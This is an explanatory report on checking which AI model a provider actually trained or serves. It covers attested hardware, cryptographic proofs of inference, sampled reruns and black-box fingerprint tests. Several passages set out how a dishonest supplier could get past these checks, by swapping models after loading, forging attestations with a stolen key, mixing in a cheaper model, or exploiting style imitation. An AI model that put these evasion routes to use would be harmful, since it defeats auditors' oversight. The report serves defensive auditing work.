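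The claim by Allen and colleagues is therefore too strong. Their survey came out in August 2026, and a month later anyone with a suitable computer could check OPEN-1B's weights against its training. The claim still fairly describes nearly all other models, whose developers haven't published what a checker would need. Allen and colleagues are also right that knowing exactly how a model was made doesn't show how it will behave. An auditor of OPEN-1B can rule out secret data, but might still overlook a harmful document among 332 million public ones.

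The main obstacle is cost. OPEN-1B's training ran about five times slower than ordinary training on the same six servers. Partly for this reason, the model was trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and its average test score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. With a fivefold slowdown, a $100 million training run would cost about $500 million, and a company is unlikely to pay the difference to make the run easier to audit.

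Newer methods slow training less. Rhyner and colleagues propose one that relies on 4-bit numbers having so few digits that the GPU can usually add a long list of their products without rounding, so the order of the additions makes no difference. The software checks whether each sum is certain to avoid rounding, and uses a slower exact method if it isn't. Training the same model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs produced identical bits, though a full training run is far longer. In tests on AMD GPUs with three models, the method made training up to 77% slower with smaller inputs and 12% to 60% slower with larger ones, which is easier to justify than a 400% slowdown.

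Another approach leaves the developer's training unchanged and gives the extra work to the auditor. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows how three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and order their sums, so that an ordinary processor can reproduce their matrix multiplications exactly. Matrix multiplications make up most of the calculation in training, but an auditor also needs to know the order in which the GPUs combined their results.

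### When the data are secret

All of these checks require the auditor to have the training data. OPEN-1B's data is public, but the developer of a medical model can't send patient records to volunteers.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to its dataset and model, for example by publishing their hashes, and then proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can then ask questions about the hidden data and receive a proof with each answer. The hospital could ask how many documents match one of its letters, and a proven answer of zero would also rule out matching documents that the developer used but left off its list.

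No one can yet identify a large language model's training data and training process in the same way. A zero-knowledge proof of a single answer from a finished model takes orders of magnitude longer to produce than the answer itself, and training requires vastly more calculation than producing one answer. Allen and colleagues describe the existing proofs of training as prototypes.

Attested training is more practical. The developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware signs a statement that includes the hashes of the training program, the data and the finished model. The statement describes the run that took place, so nobody has to repeat it and rounding doesn't matter. Erfan and colleagues mention several such systems, including AICert, which ties the training settings, dataset hashes and results together in a hardware-backed proof. Several hospitals could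 also pool their records this way and receive only the trained model, with a statement of who contributed.

Encrypting the data as they move in and out slows training. A developer that has the machines could also recover a signing key, as in the attacks of 2025, and forge the statement. The hospital would therefore want training to take place in a data centre that the developer doesn't run.

The hardware also can't check whether the data are what the developer says they are. If someone uploads an invented patient record, the attestation will still include the correct hash of that record. Allen and colleagues suggest fetching records through an oracle, a service that proves that data came from a particular website, such as a hospital's patient portal. This would prevent outsiders from submitting forged records, but it wouldn't catch mistakes in the hospital's own files.

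## How can an operator prove that the registered model is the one running?

The registry gives the hospital a hash of the model's files, and the supplier promises in the contract to use a server that has loaded them. To prove that it keeps this promise, an honest supplier can run the model on hardware that signs a statement of what it loaded, let a checker repeat some of the work, or attach a cryptographic proof to its answers. Signed statements from hardware can add as little as a few percent to the cost of a busy service, but the hospital has to trust the chip makers and whoever has the machine. Cryptographic proofs don't require this trust, but a system that Anthropic published in November 2026 uses more than 70 times the usual GPU time to prove answers from a model with 400 billion parameters.

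Such evidence would help developers themselves detect insiders who tamper with a model in service, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The report also says that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods. Auditors could then tell whether earlier test results still apply.

### One query through an attested server

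An ordinary attestation may cover only the software present at start-up, so a server can produce a valid attestation and then load the wrong model.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a system in which the approved software also hashes the model. Their prototype is a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX, connected to an Nvidia H100 GPU. On such a server, a query from the hospital would go like this:

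1. The supplier starts the protected virtual machine, and the processor hashes its software.
2. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings. It also agrees on secret keys with the virtual machine, and the two use these keys to encrypt what they send each other.
3. The hospital sends its query with an unpredictable number.
4. The software reads the model's files into protected memory, hashes them there, and runs the model.
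5. The software hashes the query and the answer. It adds these hashes, the model's hash and the hospital's number to the Intel attestation, which the processor signs.
6. The hospital checks the signatures and the number. It compares the software's hash with the approved version and the model's hash with the registry, then hashes the answer it received and compares that too.

The GPU's signature can be traced to a key built into the chip. Only one of the chip's internal processors can read this key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026).

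A dishonest supplier could try to swap something at several points:

| What the supplier swaps | What reveals or prevents it |
|---|---|
| The software, before start-up | The processor's hash of the software |
| The GPU, for one without these protections | The missing GPU report |
| The model's files, after hashing and before loading | Hashing the copy in protected memory |
| The model, after loading | Only the design of the approved software |
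| The answer, for one from another machine | The hash of the answer in the signed statement |

A hash that matches the registry doesn't prove which model is running if the program hashes the files on disk and then opens them again to load the model. The supplier controls the disk, so it can replace the files in between. Chantasantitam and colleagues avoid this by hashing only what is already in protected memory. Their virtual machine had 128 GB of memory, so it couldn't hold a much larger model all at once. A program for such a model would have to read each piece from the disk only once, hash it, and send that same copy to the GPU.

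A swap after loading is harder to rule out. Much of the software for serving models lets an operator add an adapter or load another model without a restart. The processor's hash would stay the same, because it covers the program, which already includes that feature. Whoever approves the software therefore has to confirm that it can't change models, or that it hashes each new one and includes that hash in its next statement. The hospital probably can't review the code, so it also has to trust the reviewer.

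The signed statement for an answer covers the query, the model, the tokenizer, the answer and any earlier conversation. It has no separate hash for a system prompt or a filter. The supplier could build these into the software that the processor hashes at the start, or extend the statement to cover them. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed their system so that others can add new measurements with a short script.

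### What else PAL\*M can attest

The same system can sign a chain of statements about preparing a dataset, calculating statistics on it, and training, fine-tuning, quantizing and testing a model. If the laboratory tests the model on a protected machine, its statement includes the hashes of the model, the test questions and the score. The supplier's statement for each answer also includes the model's hash. If the two model hashes match, the hospital knows that the tested model produced the answer, even if the developer never shows the hospital the weights.

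A signed statement about quantization would name the original file, the quantized file and the method. Volunteers who publish smaller versions of popular models could use it to show which original each file came from, and nobody would need to repeat the quantization.

Training data need a different kind of hash. A large dataset stays on the disk, and training software reads its records in random order, so an ordinary hash of everything it reads would be different each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record *d* together with its position number and multiply the results:

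H = h(*d*₁, 1) × h(*d*₂, 2) × … × h(*dₙ*, *n*)

H is the remainder when the product is divided by a very large prime number. The software can read the records in any order and get the same H, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But H changes if the supplier has swapped two records on the disk, because h also depends on each record's position number, so h(*d*₂, 1) × h(*d*₁, 2) gives a different result from h(*d*₁, 1) × h(*d*₂, 2).

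This takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record. Training GPT-2, an old and small language model, took 6% longer as a result. Calculating statistics on the same collection of books took 74% longer, because that task does little work on each record.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also timed answers from three models, with a single query and with a chat of 50 prompts:

| Model | One query | With attestation | Chat | With attestation |
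|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 227 s | 256 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s | 40.6 s | 471 s | 490 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s | 29.9 s | 233 s | 249 s |

The paper reports an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but this figure is the extra time divided by the total time, including the extra. Chats took 4% to 13% longer with attestation than without it, and a single query to Llama took three times as long. Hashing the weights accounted for 27 of the 29 extra seconds in the Llama query, and the signatures took less than a second. If a server hashed its model once and then answered thousands of queries, the hashing would add very little time per query.

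### What the hardware leaves out

Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service, and side channels (clues, such as timing, that let an attacker infer a secret). They checked their protocol with an automated proof tool, but the proof treats the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit. A supplier that has recovered the processor's signing key, as researchers did in 2025, could put the registered model's hash in a forged statement and run a different model. The hospital therefore still needs evidence of who has custody of the machine.

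The prototype used one GPU with 94 GB of memory, and Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits in it. They leave training across several machines to future work. The largest models need many GPUs even to answer a query, so the software would have to check a report from each GPU.

Outsiders also can't fully inspect Nvidia's protection. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of it from patents, talks and intercepted messages between its parts. A talk on the design assigns attestation to one of the GPU's internal processors, while Nvidia's patents assign it to another. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. But the discrepancy shows how little Nvidia has published about a system its customers are supposed to rely on.

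### The cost of running in protected mode

The timings for the PAL\*M prototype compare runs that were all on protected hardware, so they don't include the cost of the protection itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. They ran the same work with the protection on and off:

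| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering with a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| Answering with badly configured software | 30% to 40% |

The GPU calculates just as fast in protected mode, but it takes longer to receive instructions. Sending it one task took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because the processor has to encrypt the command. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that needed about 181 tasks for each step of generating text. With the protection on, each step took 2.41 times as long. When they bundled all the tasks into one command, it took only 1.04 times as long. Training loses more speed because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links.

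Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, but Nvidia has also reported losses in the low single digits. A hospital's supplier could probably keep its losses similarly low, although it might need patched software. The protection also keeps the host's owner from reading the weights and the patient records, so the supplier may want it anyway. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the technology as a way to protect the company's weights and its users' data.

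### How long it takes to hash a terabyte

Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long start-up or attestation takes. For a very large model, hashing might take most of that time.

In the PAL\*M tests, hashing Llama's 15 GB took about 27 seconds, or 0.55 GB per second. The virtual machine had 32 virtual processor cores, but Chantasantitam and colleagues don't say how many of them hashed the model. SHA-256 works through a file in order, so this is probably the speed of one core. At that speed, a terabyte of weights would take:

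| Cores | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 GB/s | 30 minutes |
| 8 | 4.4 GB/s | 3.8 minutes |
| 32 | 17.7 GB/s | 57 seconds |

To use several cores, the software has to hash separate pieces at the same time. A signed manifest already allows this, because it lists a hash for every file and developers usually split large models into many files. The disks would also have to deliver 17.7 GB per second to keep 32 cores busy.

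Loading the GPUs would not be the bottleneck. Asad and Grunseid found that the encrypted connection to each GPU carries about 10 GB per second. Eight GPUs would each receive 125 GB of the terabyte, which would take about 12.5 seconds if the connections work in parallel.

Even on one core, a server that restarts once a week would spend only 0.3% of its time hashing the model. Hashing the whole model again for every query would be impractical, so the hospital has to rely on the approved software to keep the model unchanged between restarts.

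### Repeating some of the work

If the hospital doesn't want to rely on special hardware, it can ask somebody else to run the model on some of its queries and compare the results. The laboratory that tested the model is a natural choice, since it already has the files.

Suppose the supplier secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its answers. If the laboratory reruns 100 randomly chosen answers, the chance that at least one came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the supplier cheats on only 1% of answers, the chance falls to 63%, and it takes about 300 checks to reach 95%. The supplier must not learn which answers the laboratory will check until it has delivered them, or it could use the registered model for only those answers.

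The laboratory also needs the full text that the model received, including any hidden system prompt, and the random seed if the supplier's software picks words at random. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have the full text or the seed. The hospital would also have to show patient records to the laboratory, unless it mixed invented records into its queries for the laboratory to check instead.

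Comparing the two answers word for word would produce many false alarms, because rounding depends on the order of the additions, as it does in training. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that this order can change with the software and with the number of queries a server processes together. Suppose two possible next words have scores of 14.02 and 14.01, and the model picks the higher. If rounding lowered the first score by 0.01 and raised the second by 0.01, the model could choose the other word, and the rest of the answer might differ too.

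The checker can feed the operator's finished answer into the model and, at each word, compare the model's internal numbers with those the operator recorded. This prevents an early difference in wording from spoiling the rest of the comparison. In the TOPLOC method, the operator provides a short hash of features of these numbers, and a checker with the model tests whether its own numbers are close enough.

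### How close is close enough?

A checker can calculate the largest possible rounding error. If a computer adds *n* numbers, and each addition may be wrong by a fraction *u*, the total error is at most about

(*n* − 1) × *u* × (|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*xₙ*|)

With ordinary 32-bit numbers, *u* is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the limit for a sum of 4,096 numbers is about 0.024% of their combined size. The actual error is usually much smaller because some results are rounded up and others down, and these errors partly cancel. If the rounding errors behave like random steps, the total error grows with the square root of *n* and is about 64 times smaller than the limit here.

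A tolerance based on the limit accepts every honest run, but it gives a cheat far more room than honest runs normally need. The alternative is to run the model on many kinds of chips, record how much the results differ, and set the tolerance just above that. This tolerance is stricter, but it may reject an honest operator with an unusual chip.

Allen and colleagues describe a method called TAO that uses both calculated limits and measured tolerances. The operator commits in advance to the model, its sequence of operations, and a measured tolerance for each operation. If a checker disputes a result, the two sides compare their intermediate results until they find one operation on which they disagree. They can halve the disputed part of the calculation in each round, so a run with a million operations takes about 20 rounds. The dispute is then small enough to settle with the calculated limit,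 or by having a committee repeat that one operation.

A tolerance for each operation can also expose quantization, though a small enough change would still pass. In a test by Song, quantizing all of a model's matrix multiplications put operations that make up 68% of its computation outside the tolerance.

### Proving the calculation itself

A cryptographic proof lets the hospital check a calculation without repeating it and without trusting any chip. A simple test for matrix multiplication shows how this is possible. Suppose the supplier says that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*, and that each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way would take about 69 billion small multiplications. The hospital can instead choose a column *r* of 4,096 random numbers and check whether

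*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes only about 50 million multiplications. If the hospital does the arithmetic modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong *C* will pass at most about once in two billion tries.

In this test, the hospital needs the tables of weights. With the newer proof systems, it needs only a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights much as a hash does. The prover shows that its calculation used the committed weights and that each step follows from the one before. For steps other than simple multiplication or addition, the prover shows that the result appears in a fixed table of correct values.

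Solberg's system works with remainders after division by the prime 2,130,706,433, so a total that is five more than this prime counts as 5. A prover could exploit this to pass off a false result, so the system also proves that every number stays within a range where this can't happen.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the company's system, FlashProve, on November 2. Researchers at Anthropic developed it with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which seems to be the largest model anyone had proved by late 2026. Solberg's own system, Sable, appeared the same month:

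| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion, all used per token |
| Hardware | One H100 GPU | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Computing time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
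| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Most of the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The two overhead ratios aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic compared its system with ordinary serving software on eight GPUs, while Solberg compared Sable with a special engine for the version of the model that Sable proves. Sable also does more work per token, since Maverick uses only a small part of its weights at a time.

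Proofs were much slower until recently. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites an older system that takes close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick. At FlashProve's average speed, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds.

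The wait for any one proof is longer than this average. According to Solberg, FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests at a time. If each has 1,024 tokens, the batch takes nearly four minutes. Each model also needs about 39 minutes of preparation, which covers roughly 16 million requests. The hospital could read an answer immediately and receive the proof later. That delay is fine for an audit, but the proof would arrive too late to stop a bad summary from reaching a doctor.

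A single proof can be cheap. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, FlashProve's average cost for 1,024 tokens would be about two-thirds of a cent. But a supplier with millions of queries would have to buy many more GPUs, because proving even one answer in 100 would add 72% to 94% to the GPU time needed to serve all the answers.

### Is the proved model the one people use?

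The proofs use exact whole numbers, so both systems first convert the model into a version without floating-point arithmetic. The supplier also has to use this version to produce the hospital's answer, or the proof will be for a different calculation.

The converted model doesn't always behave like the original. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Two words are often about equally good, so many of these differences matter little. On two newer models, Sable's versions scored within two percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

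The differences make it almost impossible to use ordinary answers with a strict proof. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic compared 192 answers from ordinary software with the converted model's top choices, and none matched at every position. This is expected, because if 6.8% of positions differ independently, a 100-token answer will match throughout less than once in 1,000 times. A registry should therefore treat the converted model as a separate model, and the laboratory should test the converted version.

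The hospital also needs to check what a proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request. It can optionally check every token, but with a looser rule than an exact match. It doesn't check random word choice or whether the supplier cut the answer short, so a summary that stops before the patient's allergies would still have a valid proof. Sable covers the whole answer, including where it should stop and any random choices.

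Sable's weakness is that each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Infobae reports that the time it takes to produce a proof might also leak information. Anthropic has published FlashProve as a research prototype and has not announced plans to use it for its commercial models.

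### Proving only random parts

An operator can avoid most of the work of a full proof by proving only a few parts of the calculation, as long as it can't predict which parts will be checked. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator puts all the intermediate numbers from a run into a hash tree and publishes the root, which commits it to those numbers. It then reveals the numbers along a randomly chosen path through the model. Committing to the run took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for a full proof with Llama-2-7B. A verifier could check the result in about 12 milliseconds. However, the operator has to reveal the weights on that path, and checking one path gives little evidence about the rest of the calculation.

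Song's FlashProve-Next also checks random parts of the calculation but hides the weights. It works with the floating-point numbers of the original run and allows a rounding tolerance for each operation, so the supplier doesn't have to convert its model. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of more than 3.8 million honest pieces of calculation.

The number of samples depends on how much cheating the hospital will accept. If a fraction *s* of the calculation is wrong, the chance that *k* samples all miss it is (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*. With *s* at one half and 105 samples, this chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song assumes that a cheat might try 2⁶⁴ times, which raises the chance of success to 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in a trillion. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all.

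With these default settings, a supplier could skip just under half of the calculation for every answer and pass. Song argues that common ways of cheating are cruder, since sending a query to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the calculation wrong. Lowering the share that a supplier could skip to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work. The method is at an earlier stage than FlashProve. A proof with 153 samples for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

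### Which method suits the hospital?

For everyday use, the hospital would do best with an attested server in a data centre whose operator it trusts. It could add occasional reruns by the laboratory, which would catch a supplier that had forged its attestations. Full proofs make more sense where the two sides distrust each other's hardware, or where a regulator needs to check a few important answers long afterwards.

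| Method | What the hospital has to trust | Extra computing | Delay | What the operator reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | The chip makers, the reviewer of the software, and whoever has the machine | About 1% to 3% if well configured, plus hashing at start-up | About a second per signed answer | Hashes of the software and model |
| Rerunning a sample | The checker | About 1% if the checker repeats one answer in 100 | Until the checker has finished | Weights, full queries and random seeds, to the checker |
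| Proof of random parts | The mathematics, the checking software, and the tolerance | From milliseconds to several minutes per answer | The same | Some weights, or none with FlashProve-Next |
| Full proof | The mathematics and the checking software | 41 to 94 times the cost of running the model | Minutes | The architecture with FlashProve, and gradually the weights with Sable |

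## Can outsiders tell from the answers which model is running?

Attestation, reruns and cryptographic proofs all need the supplier's cooperation, and a supplier that cheats has good reason to refuse. The hospital can then examine only the answers. It can compare them with answers from a trusted copy of the promised model, often for a few cents. Such tests almost always detect when a supplier has substituted an unrelated model, but they often miss smaller changes and sometimes wrongly flag honest suppliers.

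Outsiders cannot reliably identify a model by asking its name. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. With a suitable system prompt, every substitute model in Tian's tests claimed to be the promised one.

### Why a provider would swap models

The main reason for a reseller to swap models is money. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of 16 models in September 2026. A million tokens of output cost $10 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 15 cents from gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI gives away. A reseller that charges for the first and serves the second keeps almost the whole price. Quantizing the promised model saves less money but is harder to notice.

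Some changes are careless or well meant. A company may set the sampling options wrongly, or add a watermark so it can recognise its own output later.

Resellers are the most obvious suspects for running a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them, so a cheated customer would have no identifiable person to sue.

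### Could both sets of answers come from one model?

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare collections of answers instead of single ones. Two collections from the same model with the same settings should differ only by chance.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a practical test. They measure the similarity *k* of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The test then computes

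*D* = (average *k* within the trusted answers) + (average *k* within the service's answers) − 2 × (average *k* between the two groups)

Suppose the trusted copy answers "cat" and "car", and the service answers "dog" and "dot". The two trusted answers share two characters, and so do the service's two answers. Of the four pairs with one answer from each group, only "cat" and "dot" share a character, so these pairs share 0.25 characters on average. *D* is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25, or 3.5. If one model had produced all the answers, *D* would be zero on average.

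To test whether *D* is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle all the answers, split them into two new groups, and compute *D* again. After a thousand shuffles, the auditor raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits gave a *D* at least as large as the original. An honest service therefore has about a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. It detected every swap among 13 models except swaps within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four.

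In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's, because their answers differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. The significance threshold was 1%, stricter than usual, so chance probably explains few of the failures. Gao's colleague Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the code is public and others can repeat the test.

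The result was an early warning, but it is weak evidence about the market today. It also doesn't show that anyone swapped a model. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but heavy changes to the right model could also cause a difference that large.

### Newer audits

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the match was not the model the reseller claimed to sell. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

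A few of these failures look like errors in the test. It identified one reseller's GPT-5-mini as GPT-5 and another's GPT-4o-mini as GPT-4o. The larger models cost more to use, so a dishonest reseller would have no reason to substitute them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also set up six services of their own, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. The test by Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged them 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of the substitutions.

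On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash service scored 83.82%, while all three resellers scored about 37%. Yet LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. For a hospital, this is the audit's most worrying result, because services that passed the identity test still got most of the medical questions wrong. The resellers may have run the right model with bad settings, or LLMmap may have been wrong three times.

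Ordinary hosting companies also differ from one another. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared companies that offered the same downloadable model through the marketplace OpenRouter, and could tell 14 of 15 pairs of companies apart. They attributed this to differences in precision and low-level software. If nearly every honest host differs measurably from the others, a measurable difference is weak evidence that a host is dishonest.

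### Ranks and random numbers

Gao and colleagues' test sends the same prompts again and again, which a dishonest provider could notice. In June 2025, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, described a test that sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary conversation. It works like this:

1. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the service and gets one answer to each.
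2. A trusted copy of the model answers every prompt 100 times.
3. The auditor scores all the answers by how predictable their words are to the trusted copy.
4. For each prompt, the auditor notes where the service's answer ranks among the 100 trusted ones.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is as likely to rank 7th as 93rd, and over 100 prompts the ranks spread out evenly. A different model's ranks bunch up, for example near the unpredictable end. The auditor needs the weights to compute the scores, so the test doesn't work for closed models.

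Zhu and colleagues tried the test on services that swapped from none to all of their answers, and averaged the detection rates. The averages were 39%, 59% and 64% for 4-bit versions of three models, but only between 5% and 13% for 8-bit versions. For two of the three 8-bit versions, the average was no higher than the test's false-alarm rate. The test would probably fail to detect a supplier that quantizes moderately.

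A trivial difference can also trigger an alarm. In a check of live services, Gao and colleagues' test flagged Mistral on Hugging Face in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged it in 21% of trials.

Other tests rely on language models being bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough* (July 2026), Bruckner asked 165 models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner asked ten such questions in four languages, including some about colours, animals and coin flips. The frequencies of a model's answers form a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern that helps to tell it from other models. Collecting all 165 fingerprints cost $34.44.

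Bruckner measures the distance between two fingerprints on a scale from 0 to 1. Two samples from the same model were typically 0.14 apart, and samples from different models 0.46. When two companies ran the same model, the distance was 0.23, and in 10 of 34 such comparisons it was in the range normally seen between different models. Changed weights, permitted quantization or caching could explain these cases.

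A provider can also mix models, sending only some queries to the cheap one. Suppose it does this with a share *s* of queries, and a share *q* of the cheap model's answers are ones that the promised model would almost never give. The chance that at least one of *m* answers gives the provider away is

1 − (1 − *sq*)*ᵐ*

If the provider swaps 30% of answers (*s*), *q* is 10% and the auditor sends 80 queries, the chance of detecting a swap is 91%. If the provider swaps only 5% of answers, the chance falls to 33%. IRIS, a test by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, uses random numbers and strings, and estimates in advance how many queries the auditor will need.

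In October 2026, Miao and colleagues published a test of five questions, such as picking a letter or a colour from a list. The auditor asks each one 50 times and compares how often each choice comes up. One check costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time collection of 5,000 trusted answers per model.

| Test | Queries to the service | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | 5% by design | 77% for quantized or watermarked models (median) |
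| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 5% by design | 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions, averaged over all degrees of mixing |
| Bruckner, short version | About 120 | 10.6% | 89.4% for a different model |
| Bruckner, full version | About 600 | 7.3% | 92.7% for a different model |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | 80 | 1.7% | 85% when the service swaps 30% of its answers |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | 5% by design | Over 99% for a different model |

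The rows describe tasks of different difficulty, so they can't be used to rank the tests. The 85% for IRIS leaves out a fifth of the model pairs, mostly closely related models, which the test couldn't separate well enough. Miao and colleagues' detection rate comes from four promised models they examined closely. They report that the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for these models, but 15 of every 16 services in that calculation were dishonest, so a test that caught every dishonest service and wrongly accused 5% of honest ones would score 99.7%.

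### Marking the reasoning summaries

Some services accompany each answer with a reasoning summary, a short account of how the model reached that answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues put a hidden mark in this summary (*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, October 2026). The provider has to help set this up, but afterwards the auditor needs only the summary and the name of the promised model.

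For each model, the auditor secretly chooses about 30% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary. A small adapter then nudges the model towards these tokens when it writes reasoning summaries. If tokens fell into the secret set independently, an unmarked summary of 200 tokens would contain about 60 of them, give or take six or seven. A summary with 90 would almost certainly carry the mark.

The experiments covered four models with at most seven billion parameters. The check caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, with false alarms held to 1%. Light editing made no difference. Rewriting the summary with many different words cut detection to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. An attacker who trained another model to imitate marked summaries got up to 63% of forgeries past the check.

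The mark also covers only the reasoning summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier could have the promised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. A supplier that refuses to give any proof would presumably refuse to use this method too, so it is best suited to contracts that require it from the start.

### A model that picks up another's style

A model's fingerprint can change between conversations, though these tests mostly assume that it doesn't. In November 2026, Tian showed that when a model continues a conversation that another model began, its replies take on the other model's recognisable style.

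A reseller can exploit this by using the promised model for the first four exchanges of a conversation and a cheaper one for the rest. Chat software resends the whole conversation with every new message, so later exchanges cost more. In Tian's eight-exchange conversations, switching after the fourth cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

Tian trained a program to recognise models by their writing, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet, the program detected 97% of DeepSeek's replies in conversations DeepSeek had handled from the start, but 72% when it took over from Sonnet partway through. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same family as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%. Training the program on conversations that switched models improved detection of DeepSeek, which was in the training data, but not of MiniMax, which wasn't.

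To find the cause, Tian changed the earlier replies and kept the next question the same. When another model paraphrased the replies, much of the effect disappeared. When a third model rewrote them in its own style, the substitute moved towards that model instead. The substitute was therefore imitating style, and Tian found little word-for-word copying. The effect was still present six exchanges later.

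Random-number questions still exposed every substitute after a switch, but they also caused false alarms, because a model's "random" choices change during a long conversation even when the model hasn't been switched. Gemma picked the digit 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. An auditor who had collected the trusted answers in fresh conversations would have wrongly flagged Gemma as a substitute every time and Claude Sonnet 28% of the time. Used this way, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected each of the nine models Tian tried in 55% to 100% of attempts.

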